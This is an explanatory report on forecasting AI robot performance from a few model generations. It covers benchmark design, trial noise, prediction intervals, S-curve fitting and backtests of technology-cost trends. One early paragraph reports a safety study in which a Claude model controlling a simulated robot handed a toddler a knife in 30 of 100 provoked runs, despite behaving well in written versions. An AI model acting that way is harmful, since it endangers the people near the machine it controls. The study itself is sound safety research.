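# Extrapolating AI performance on physical tasks from a few model generations

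## Robot tests, model generations and trend lines

In November 2026, *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) used an index of robot ability to make two forecasts for the year ahead. If progress continued at its pace since September, the best AI system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test. At the pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter of them.

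A forecaster extrapolates by fitting a line to the scores of successive AI models on a test and reading off the line's value at a later date. The tests here consist of embodied tasks, such as folding a shirt, driving or walking to a goal, which a machine does by moving a real or simulated body.

The answers bear on decisions that take years to carry out. Labour ministries need to know which manual jobs machines may take over, and when to pay for retraining. Armed forces order equipment a decade ahead and have to guess what autonomous machines will be able to do when it arrives. In industrial policy, aைn open question in 2026 was whether general AI models would speed up robotics, where laboratories had mostly scaled their own models on their own data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) addresses that question. Safety researchers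 need to know how soon general models could run real kitchen robots, because some have acted dangerously in simulation. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five of Anthropic's Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in six everyday scenes. One of the models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, though the models nearly always behaved well in written versions of the same scenes. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the 30% rate is not an estimate of what would happen in homes.

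### What goes into a robot test

A robot test is a list of tasks, each with a starting scene, a goal and a rule for deciding whether the robot reached it. Each attempt at a task is a trial, also called an episode or rollout. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the task.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a typical recent test design. A model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a head camera in ten household and light industrial tasks. It gets five practice trials per task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. To succeed at the coffee task, the robot must pass at least 150 ml of water through the dripper and spill at most 5%. In the plant task, it must give every pot 60 ml and spill at most 20%. A full success earns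 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer. Each task's score is the average over its ten test trials, and the model's score is the average over the ten tasks.

Partial credit narrows the gap between two of the models on this test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 with partial credit and completed 61 of its 100 trials, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and completed 43. Astra therefore led by 13.5 points with partial credit and by 18 when only completed trials counted. Both measures also average over tasks of very different difficulty. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

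Researchers can disagree about whether a robot has succeeded. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate over the table, set the cup down and tip it over. Two of them counted the trial as a failure and the third as a success. They advise writing a detailed success rule beforehand and having someone other than its author do the grading. The field has been slow to agree on common rules. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 learning methods for multi-fingered robot hands and found that 98 had a stated success criterion, no two of them the same, and only 70 had a stated number of trials. For grasping, one paper required the hand to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation. A forecaster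 who fits a trend to success rates from different papers may therefore be combining measurements of different things.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a 90% success rate with second attempts allowed is a weaker result than 90% on the first try. They also note that a robot must get through every stage of a multi-stage task, so the chances multiply. A robot that completes each of five stages 90% of the time finishes only 59% of its trials, while one that completes each stage 98% of the time finishes 90%. In an extreme case reported by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one system completed only 4 of 23 trials of a pancake task. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23, and its failures came almost entirely when lifting the pancake afterwards. Fixing that one step might raise the success rate from 17% to nearly 100%, but the success rate alone doesn't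 show this.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) with 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, because simulation and hardware each have drawbacks. A simulator can run many scenes at once and reset them easily, but it only partly captures contact, motor error and camera noise. Real trials include all of these but are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. Simulation can still rank systems well in favourable cases. Gao and colleagues cite a simulator, adjusted to look like the real scene, whose scores correlated at 0.92 with real success rates across six versions of robot software.

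Another of Kress-Gazit's examples shows how hard it is to reproduce results on real hardware. A shirt-folding system succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the team recreated the same starting positions, and the system failed all 8 trials. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400.

### Two kinds of system

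A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Developers now build these policies in two quite different ways.

A vision-language-action model learns from robot data to map camera images and a written instruction directly to movements. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a well-known example. The other kind is a general language model, like those people use for writing and programming, that was not built specifically for robots. It receives camera images and issues commands or writes code that moves the robot. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares the language model to a puppeteer because it runs in the cloud and needs no tuning to one kind of body.

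For years many researchers thought language models were unfit for full control of robots. According to Isola, they considered the models too slow for real-world motion, poor at spatial reasoning and weak on physical cause and effect. Opinion shifted in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. After five iterations the painting was strikingly good. This was a demonstration with one arm and one subject, but test results also favoured language models, and by November they held the top two places in Playground's index. Isola still considers the delay between commands and doubts about reliability to be real limits.

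Language models complicate trend lines because their scores depend on how they are connected to the robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let the same models set motor forces directly, write a controller program, train a controller by trial and error, or steer a ready-made robot policy. They found that the robot's body and the control method mattered as much as the model did. They also paused the simulator while the model generated each command. Without the pause, balancing a legged robot would have required about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every few seconds. Scores obtained this way are best-case estimates. If the connecting software improves between two releases, the trend line will show that improvement as progress in the model.

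### Why the points are so few

Each model generation, meaning each release in a developer's line of models, gives one point on a trend line. Releases come months apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the robot model π0 to 31 October 2024 and its successor, π0.5, to 22 April 2025. At that spacing, two years of releases would give about five points. General language models arrive faster. GPT-6.2 Astra came eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

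Trials also take time and money. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists hardware and the labour of resetting the scene after each attempt as expenses that a text benchmark does not have. Measuring a success rate precisely takes many attempts. If a robot succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent trials, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Gao and colleagues calculate that with 20 trials and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. They also find that distinguishing a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 356 trials of each.

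When success rates are high, failures are rare and it takes many trials to observe them. Even 20 successes in 20 trials support only a claim that the success rate is 83% or better. Paxton (2026) reports a remark by Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because getting a good signal takes so long once models do fairly well. One way to reduce the testing needed is to compare systems in pairs and compute a rating, as in chess. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* favours such tournaments because they need fewer costly runs. However, a rating shows how a system compares with its rivals, not how often it completes the task.

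Testing is getting faster, however. The company XDOF runs a test called Ember-0, which has 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot and 30 trials of each. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, six workstations running in parallel complete all 480 trials in a day. A laboratory with that equipment is probably limited more by how many new models there are to test than by how many trials it can run.

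Robot tests don't stay useful for long, and a forecaster who moves to a new one has no past scores to extrapolate from. On Ember-0, the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model spread out a T-shirt, a task that every earlier system had failed, over 143 valid attempts. XDOF already expects models to saturate the test before long, scoring so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. A week after that report, a harder test called Robots' Last Exam opened to the public. It starts with ten real work scenes, such as making milk tea and running a till. The two leading models scored zero on its manipulation tasks, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

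### From scores to a line

The forecaster first chooses a measure, such as success rate, a score with partial credit, a rating, or the time or cost of a completed task, and then chooses which models to include. Most trend lines use a frontier series, which includes only the best score reached by each date. This series can never fall, and it tends to include lucky results, because a model that was lucky in its trials is more likely to set a new best score.

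The leading models in Epoch AI's frontier series for general AI ability can be close together. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025 (90% uncertainty range 142.6 to 147.3), and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April (145.3 to 148.5). The ranges overlap, so although o3 probably ranks higher, the size of its lead is quite uncertain.

The scale matters more than it looks. Suppose a forecaster has only the two Ember-0 scores, 19.6% and 41.2%, and carries the change forward by equal intervals of eleven weeks. Three reasonable-sounding assumptions lead to these results:

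| What stays constant | After one interval | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 21.6 percentage points | 62.8% | 84.4% | 106.0% |
| Success rate multiplies by 2.10 | 86.6% | 182% | 383% |
| Odds of success multiply by 2.87 | 66.8% | 85.3% | 94.3% |

A success rate *p* cannot exceed 100%, so the first two assumptions must fail at some point. The third avoids this problem by using odds, which are successes divided by failures. The logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is called the log-odds. If progress starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near 100%, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. The standard S-curve, the logistic, becomes a straight line in log-odds. The slope of that line can be stated as a doubling time, the time the odds take to double, which is about seven weeks in the Ember-0 example. Two points are not enough to show whether real progress follows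 this curve.

The forecaster then fits a trend line, usually by finding the straight line *y* = *a* + *bt*, with *t* for time, that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The forecaster must also decide how far back to go, and Playground's two answers differed only in this choice. Over two years, the leading system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months; after the start of September, they doubled about every five weeks. The shorter period is the better guide if there was a structural break in September, meaning a lasting change in the rate or form of the trend, but the longer period is better if a couple of unusually strong releases just happened to come close together.

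Last, the forecaster extends the trend line. A single predicted number is of little use without a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future result with a stated probability. To test the method, the forecaster can run a backtest, which means making a forecast using only what people knew at some past date and comparing it with what followed. With many forecasts, the forecaster can also check calibration, for instance whether events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time.

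### A score, a skill that travels, a working machine

Extending a trend line through test scores predicts only future test scores. Readers often want to know something else, and people tend to confuse these scores with two other prediction targets because they use the same words for all three.

Transfer is success with objects, places or robot bodies that the system did not meet in training. Epoch AI reviewed robot abilities task by task and found few demonstrations of transfer, so it advises against assuming transfer unless someone has shown it. The main exceptions were laundry folding and tidying, where Physical Intelligence's models worked in unfamiliar homes. In the same company's demonstrations of unlocking with a key, the robot oriented the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those same locks.

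The other target is reliable commercial use, the top of Epoch AI's five levels of readiness. It does not always come after success on the benchmark and in transfer. Robots already pick goods commercially in warehouses with little need for transfer, because the owner can arrange the building around the machine. But the work does require high reliability. Roboticists whom Epoch AI interviewed put it above 99% in such warehouses, possibly at 99.9%, whereas Physical Intelligence's robot averaged around 52% on a set of hard household-style challenges that included the key.

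Percentages make it easy to underestimate how far a good score is from that standard. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds of success by eleven, as much as going from 50% to about 92%. A robot that finished nine in ten of the hardest tasks would still need that elevenfold improvement to match the machines in the warehouse.

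## What a line through three to six points can show

The standard prediction interval around a trend line is often very wide when the line is fitted to only three to six points, even if the points lie close to the line.

### The interval around a fitted line

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page of university teaching material, sets out the formula. For a line fitted to *n* points, the interval for a new result at date *x* is

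ŷ ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − x̄)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)²)

Here ŷ is the height of the line at date *x*, and *s* is the scatter, roughly the typical vertical distance between the points and the line. To find *s*, the forecaster adds the squared distances, divides by *n* − 2 and takes the square root. The divisor is *n* − 2 because a line can always pass exactly through two points, so only the points beyond the second provide information about scatter.

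The three terms under the root come from separate sources of error. The 1 comes from the scatter of the new result, which more points would not reduce. The 1/*n* comes from uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term comes from uncertainty about the line's slope. It grows with the distance between the target date and x̄, the average date of the points, and shrinks if the points span a longer period.

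The multiplier *t*, from Student's t distribution, corrects for *s* being only an estimate, which can be too small when a few points lie close to a line by luck. For a 95% interval, *t* is 12.7 with three points, 4.3 with four, 3.2 with five and 2.8 with six, and it approaches 1.96 as more points are added. A fourth point therefore cuts the multiplier by about two thirds, but a sixth cuts it by only about an eighth.

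### Five invented scores

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and five successive models score 10, 18, 22, 41 and 52% on a robot test. In log-odds, these scores are −2.20, −1.52, −1.27, −0.36 and 0.08. The best line through them rises by 1.14 a year, so the odds of success double about every seven months. The fit looks excellent, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of about 0.98 and a scatter *s* of only 0.15.

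One year after the last release, the line reaches a log-odds of 1.23, or a success rate of 77%. That date is two years after the average date of the points, so the root is √(1 + 0.2 + 1.6), or 1.67. Multiplying this by the scatter and by *t* gives a margin of 0.82 either way. In percentages, the interval runs from about 60% to 89%.

If the forecaster drops the earliest points, the prediction barely moves but the interval grows enormously:

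| Points used | *t* | Scatter *s* | Prediction one year ahead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.2 | 0.15 | 77% | 60 to 89% |
| Last four | 4.3 | 0.19 | 77% | 42 to 94% |
| Last three | 12.7 | 0.19 | 82% | 1 to 99.9% |

By this formula, the last three scores rule out almost nothing about the following year, even though most people would see a clear trend in them. The scores climb from 22 to 52%, and a line fits them with an R² of 0.96.

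Looking further ahead causes a different problem, because an interval that looks precise can cover very different failure rates. Three years after the last release, the five-point line gives 97% success, with an interval of about 90 to 99%. The failure rate could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, which would be a good test score, to about 1%, which would match the reliability of a warehouse machine.

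Even these intervals are valid only if a straight line in log-odds is the right form and the errors are independent. Penn State adds that the target should lie within the range of the data, which no forecast satisfies. Independence is doubtful too, because successive releases share training data, code and hardware, so if one release beats the line, the next is likely to as well. If such errors accumulate, as in a random walk, the formula understates how fast uncertainty grows with distance.

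### Noise in each score

The formula treats each score as exact, but a score is an estimate from a limited number of trials. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes in 100 trials on the simulated humanoid test are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 51 to 70%.

That range applies to independent trials, but these were ten trials of each of ten tasks. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra succeeded in every trial of four tasks and in none of a fifth. About half of the variation in its results was therefore between tasks, so repeating a task added less information than trying a new one would have. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per task and *ρ* is the share of variation between tasks. With *m* at 10 and *ρ* at one half, the 100 trials are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and the range widens to roughly 40 to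 80%. This correction is appropriate if the ten tasks represent household and light industrial work in general, but it isn't needed to predict scores on the same ten tasks. Gao and colleagues give other reasons why robot trials may be correlated, such as a shared set-up, the same operator or one continuous run.

Trial noise also affects how the invented example should be read. If each of the five scores came from 100 independent trials, chance alone would scatter the points by about 0.25 in log-odds. The actual scatter was 0.15, so the excellent fit would be partly luck. The large *t* multiplier compensates here, since 3.2 times 0.15 is about the same as 1.96 times 0.25. With only 20 trials per score, chance would scatter the points by about 0.56, and the one-year interval should be at least 35 to 96%, however well the points lined up.

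Policies are usually tested in 10 to 60 real trials per setting, according to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* That may be too few to show whether a new policy is an improvement. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of one policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another that succeeded in 11 of 17 (65%). There is still an 11% chance that the lower-scoring policy is better.

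Researchers can also bias a comparison by choosing when to stop testing. If they look at an inconclusive result and then run more trials, the standard test no longer limits false positives to the stated rate. Snyder and colleagues designed a test that controls the overall risk of a false positive while letting the evaluator stop and declare a winner after any pair of trials, up to a fixed maximum. It needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores with partial credit, which separate policies faster than pass-or-fail results, and reduces the testing needed by up to 70% compared with fixed-size tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones in a single confidence interval.

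All of this makes each point cheaper or more precise, but a forecaster with three model generations still has three points.

### What it takes to measure one point well

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is one of the most careful robot evaluations so far. It compares policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks and then tuned to a single task with policies trained from scratch on that task alone.

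The evaluation included about 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Each policy got 50 trials per real task and condition, and about 200 per simulated task. The real robots' operators did not know which policy they were testing. They tried every policy from one starting scene, in random order, before moving to the next. They positioned the objects by matching the camera view to a reference image. Other staff regraded about 27% of the real trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

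When the researchers pooled the tasks, the pretrained and tuned policies outperformed the specialists, both in simulation and on real robots. Results on single tasks were much less clear. Among 16 simulated tasks that had been part of pretraining, the tuned policies were significantly better on only three under ordinary conditions, and on ten when the researchers changed features such as lighting, textures and camera positions. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, Epoch AI's review of robot abilities, summarise the result as the pretrained model matching or beating the specialists on nearly all tasks. That is accurate, but on 12 of those 16 tasks under ordinary conditions, "matching" means that about 200 trials of each policy showed no significant difference.

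Barreiros and colleagues note that with 50 trials, the confidence interval is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Trend lines have the same problem. If each generation improves on the last by ten points and is tested in 50 trials, the results can easily put two neighbouring generations in the wrong order.

Even this evaluation did not measure the variation between training runs. Training is partly random, so a second run on the same data would produce a somewhat different policy, but Barreiros and colleagues considered measuring the difference too expensive. After the tests, they also discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. In a smaller check, the error had only a slight effect under ordinary conditions, but they found that the choice of scaling often matters more than changes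 to a model's design. Part of the gap between two points on a trend line may come from details like this, which are of little use in predicting the next generation's performance.

### Curves that agree early and part later

Other shapes fit the invented scores about as well as the log-odds line does. An exponential curve through the same five scores also has an R² of about 0.98, and a straight line in percentage points has an R² of 0.95. The straight line gives 71% for the following year, and the exponential gives 126%. The five scores alone don't rule out the exponential, but its 126% does, because a score can't exceed 100%.

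S-curves and exponentials look alike at first for a simple mathematical reason. The logistic curve follows the equation

*y*′ = *k* *y* (1 − *y*/*L*)

where *y*′ is the speed of growth, *k* the initial growth rate and *L* the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is nearly that of exponential growth, *y*′ = *ky*. Early data therefore contain plenty of information about *k* and hardly any about *L*.

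*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs S-shaped curves whose early data contain no information about the ceiling. Each curve grows purely exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest one starts to slow, and even an infinite number of perfect measurements before that point would not distinguish them.

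One simulation resembles the situation of a robot forecaster. Each of its 500 runs estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points in the early part of the curve. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 if the growth rate was already known. A real forecaster has only one set of five points, and a single estimate is far less certain than these averages suggest. The method also had some help, because it began by treating every ceiling from 0 to 2 as equally likely, a range centred on the right answer.

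Such fits tend to underestimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues find that fitted curves usually place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at around twice the current level, regardless of where they really are. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound in most cases. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports the same bias after 15,000 to 20,000 fits of his own. To correct for this, he fits a curve several times with different weights on the points and keeps the highest plausible ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

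*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) derives a rule of thumb from some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling of a logistic curve when the data come only from its early and middle parts. The rule of thumb is hard to apply to a trend still in progress, because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't know whether the data have reached half of it.

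A success rate cannot exceed 100%, but the practical ceiling of a test may be lower for years. If two of a test's ten tasks are too hard for any current or foreseeable model, scores will level off at 80%. Refitting the five invented scores with a ceiling of 80% leaves R² at about 0.98, but it lowers the prediction one year ahead from 77% to 69% and the prediction three years ahead from 97% to 79%. Both ceilings fit the scores almost equally well, so the forecaster has to examine the tasks to choose between them. Ratings, and the length of task a model can manage, may have no known ceiling.

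The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a language model fails half the time. It found that this length had grown exponentially since 2019, with an R² of 0.98. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data and put its turning point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They also built a model in which reasoning ability multiplies the ability of the underlying language model, with a separate S-curve for each. That model's curve matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

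Ge and colleagues offered this as a plausible rival to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and did not claim that a plateau was certain. No plateau had appeared by November 2026, when METR reported that task lengths were doubling about every 3.6months, faster than the seven months in its original study. The simple S-curve gave the worse forecast even though it had fitted the earlier data better, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison of fit was not quite fair, because they had minimised errors in task length itself and METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of task length.

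### Starting dates and record-setters

The forecaster chooses which data points to fit, and the formula does not adjust for how they were chosen. In the invented example, starting with the third release instead of the first raised the prediction by five points. The same choice made a much larger difference in Playground's index.

A 95% interval is valid only if the forecaster chose the starting date without looking at the results. Trying several dates and keeping the most striking trend is much like running extra trials until a comparison looks significant. A structural break is a good reason to start late, but five scores can hardly show one by themselves. If the forecaster splits them into two and three, a line will pass exactly through the first two, and the 95% interval for a line through the last three will use a t multiplier of 12.7.

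Frontier series are selective too. METR labelled 15 of its 28 models as state of the art, and Ge and colleagues used only those. Luck can affect the resulting trend considerably. Suppose five developers each release a model with a true success rate of 50%, and each model gets 50 trials. The best of the five will score about 58% on average. If only one developer had released such a model the year before, the record would typically have risen from 50% to 58% without any progress. Testing each record-setter again and plotting only the second score would remove most of this bias.

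A series of record scores also violates the assumption that errors are independent. After one lucky result, the record stays the same until another model beats it, so a single error can affect several dates.

### Tasks of many steps

Most useful physical work consists of many steps. Because the chances multiply, a robot that completes each step with probability *p* completes a task of *k* steps with probability *p*ᵏ, and this can make progress look sudden. Suppose that each model generation halves the failure rate per step:

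| Generation | Success per step | 10-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 94% | 53% |

Someone who followed only the 100-step task would see almost no successful trials for two generations, then see the robot finish more than half of them three generations later. Yet the improvement per step was perfectly regular throughout. On the single-step test, progress would seem to slow down, because the gains shrink from five percentage points to less than one.

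Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't solve the problem. A straight line through the log-odds of the 100-step scores for generations 2 and 3 predicts 56% for generation 4 and 95% for generation 5, far above the actual 28% and 53%. A forecaster could therefore be too pessimistic after two generations and too optimistic after three.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reverses the calculation to find the longest task that a system can complete with probability *s*. If the system succeeds at each step with probability *p*, that task has about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a 50% chance of completing the task, this gives about 7 steps when *p* is 90%, 69 when it is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. At high success rates, halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the length of task the system can complete. Steady exponential growth in task length, like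 the growth METR found, is therefore compatible with ever smaller gains in the success rate per step.

The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that no mistake can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task made of identical steps, in which the model looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% per step, that would have taken 69 turns. The drop was partly because models became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness.

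Success rates on physical tasks can be lower or higher than the formula predicts. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that whether a later step is feasible depends on the physical state that earlier steps have left behind. A badly placed plate can spoil every later step, even if putting it down counted as a success. But a robot that notices it has dropped a sock can pick it up again, which can save a trial that the formula would count as lost. For long tasks, a forecaster should therefore extrapolate the success rate of each step separately, including recoveries, and then check the combined figure against complete trials.

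## How well past technology trends predicted later performance

Many older technologies have records long enough to check whether past trends lasted, which can't be judged from only five scores. Researchers have backtested forecasts on such records and measured the errors. Most of the records are of production costs, so the results need some adapting before they apply to robots.

### Two rules for falling costs

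Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any steady exponential improvement over time. For a product with unit cost *c* in year *t*, the rule is

ln *c* = *a* − *μt*

so the cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law goes back to a 1936 study of aeroplanes by Theodore Wright. It relates cost to experience, measured by the total number of units made so far, *z*:

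ln *c* = *b* − *w* ln *z*

Under this rule, the cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles. For solar panels *w* is about 0.38, so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2 to the power −0.38, a drop of 23%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these two rules with four others on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data. For each past year, they fitted every rule to the earlier data, forecast costs for the later years, and recorded the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs.

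Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. A rule based on annual production alone, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short horizons. A rule combining time with total production fitted past data well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

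Their solar forecast, based on data ending in 2009, projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error is a factor of two after 11 years and a factor of five or more after 21. These ranges show typical errors, so 95% intervals would be wider.

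Wright's and Moore's laws performed alike because production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that when total production grows exponentially, so that ln *z* = *gt*, Wright's law becomes ln *c* = *b* − *wgt*, which is Moore's law with *μ* = *wg*. The two laws were therefore hard to tell apart in the data. If production suddenly sped up, Wright's law implies that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law implies that they would keep falling at the same rate. Someone who forecasts robot performance by fitting scores against dates is making the Moore's law assumption, and the forecast holds only if whatever drives progress keeps growing at its past rate.

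### Why errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replaced the fitted line with a random walk with drift. Let *y* be the logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by a constant drift *μ* plus a random shock *n*, with standard deviation *K*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

In a random walk, a shock permanently shifts later values, whereas a deviation from a fitted line does not carry over to the next observation. If a shortage raises a product's price by 10% this year, the random-walk forecast for every later year also rises by 10%.

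The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes, then extends it *τ* years from the latest cost. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks arrive. There will be *τ* of them, and the variances of independent shocks add up, giving *τK*².
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*. The same mistake enters the forecast every year, so after *τ* years it is *τ* times as large and its variance is *τ*² times as large, giving *τ*²*K*²/*m*.

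The past shocks that distort the drift estimate are independent of the future shocks, so their contributions to the expected squared error add up to *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*). A longer record reduces only the second term.

The forecaster doesn't know *K* either and has to estimate it from the same *m* changes. Measured in units of that estimate, errors follow Student's t distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which adds a factor to the expected squared error:

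(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The formula gives these results for a forecast five years ahead. The last column assumes an estimated volatility of 0.1, or yearly shocks of about 10%.

| Data points | Yearly changes *m* | Expected squared error | Typical error in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | no finite value | no finite value |
| 5 | 4 | 34 | factor of 1.8 |
| 6 | 5 | 20 | factor of 1.6 |
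| 11 | 10 | 9.6 | factor of 1.4 |
| 21 | 20 | 7.0 | factor of 1.3 |

With only three changes, the estimate of *K* is sometimes close to zero because the changes happen to be nearly equal. Dividing the errors by such a small estimate makes them so large that their squares have no finite average. A 95% interval still exists, but it uses a t multiplier of 4.3. Most robot trend lines fall in the top rows of this table or above it, because three to six model generations give only two to five changes.

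### Thousands of forecasts checked

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew much as the formula implies as forecasts looked further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, so its intervals should be about 40% wider.

The probable cause is that shocks in neighbouring years are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond added this correlation to their model and adjusted its strength until the predicted errors matched the real ones in size. That match is therefore only weak evidence for the model. Better evidence is that a single setting worked across all 20 horizons and also gave the right spread of large and small errors. However, the model needed a correlation of 0.63 on their scale,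 much stronger than the average of about 0.25 they found in the individual series. They could not tell whether the model was correctly specified.

Forecast errors kept falling as Farmer and Lafond raised the number of past changes they used from 4 to 16, roughly as they would if the trends were stable. Some technologies had structural breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make old data harmful on average. This is some reason to prefer the earlier of two possible starting dates unless there is independent evidence of a break. For Playground's robot index, that would mean preferring the two-year trend to the trend since September.

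Fast-improving technologies were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, the yearly volatility *K* was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, with a volatility of about 2%. The cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year in logarithms, or 39%, with a volatility of 0.24. For DNA sequencing, the yearly fall in logarithms was 0.84 and the volatility was 0.83. If robot ability follows the same pattern, its rapid progress in 2026 is a reason to expect large forecast errors in either direction.

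Even a long price record leaves a wide range of possible future prices. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their rounded parameters give a median of about $0.15 per watt for 2030, with a 95% interval from $0.02 to $1.13.

### Does knowing future production help?

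Wright's law seems to have an advantage over Moore's in a backtest, because the researcher can give it the true production figures for the years being forecast. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) did this for 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, again with six years of data per forecast. Wright's law was still only slightly more accurate. When one law overestimated progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

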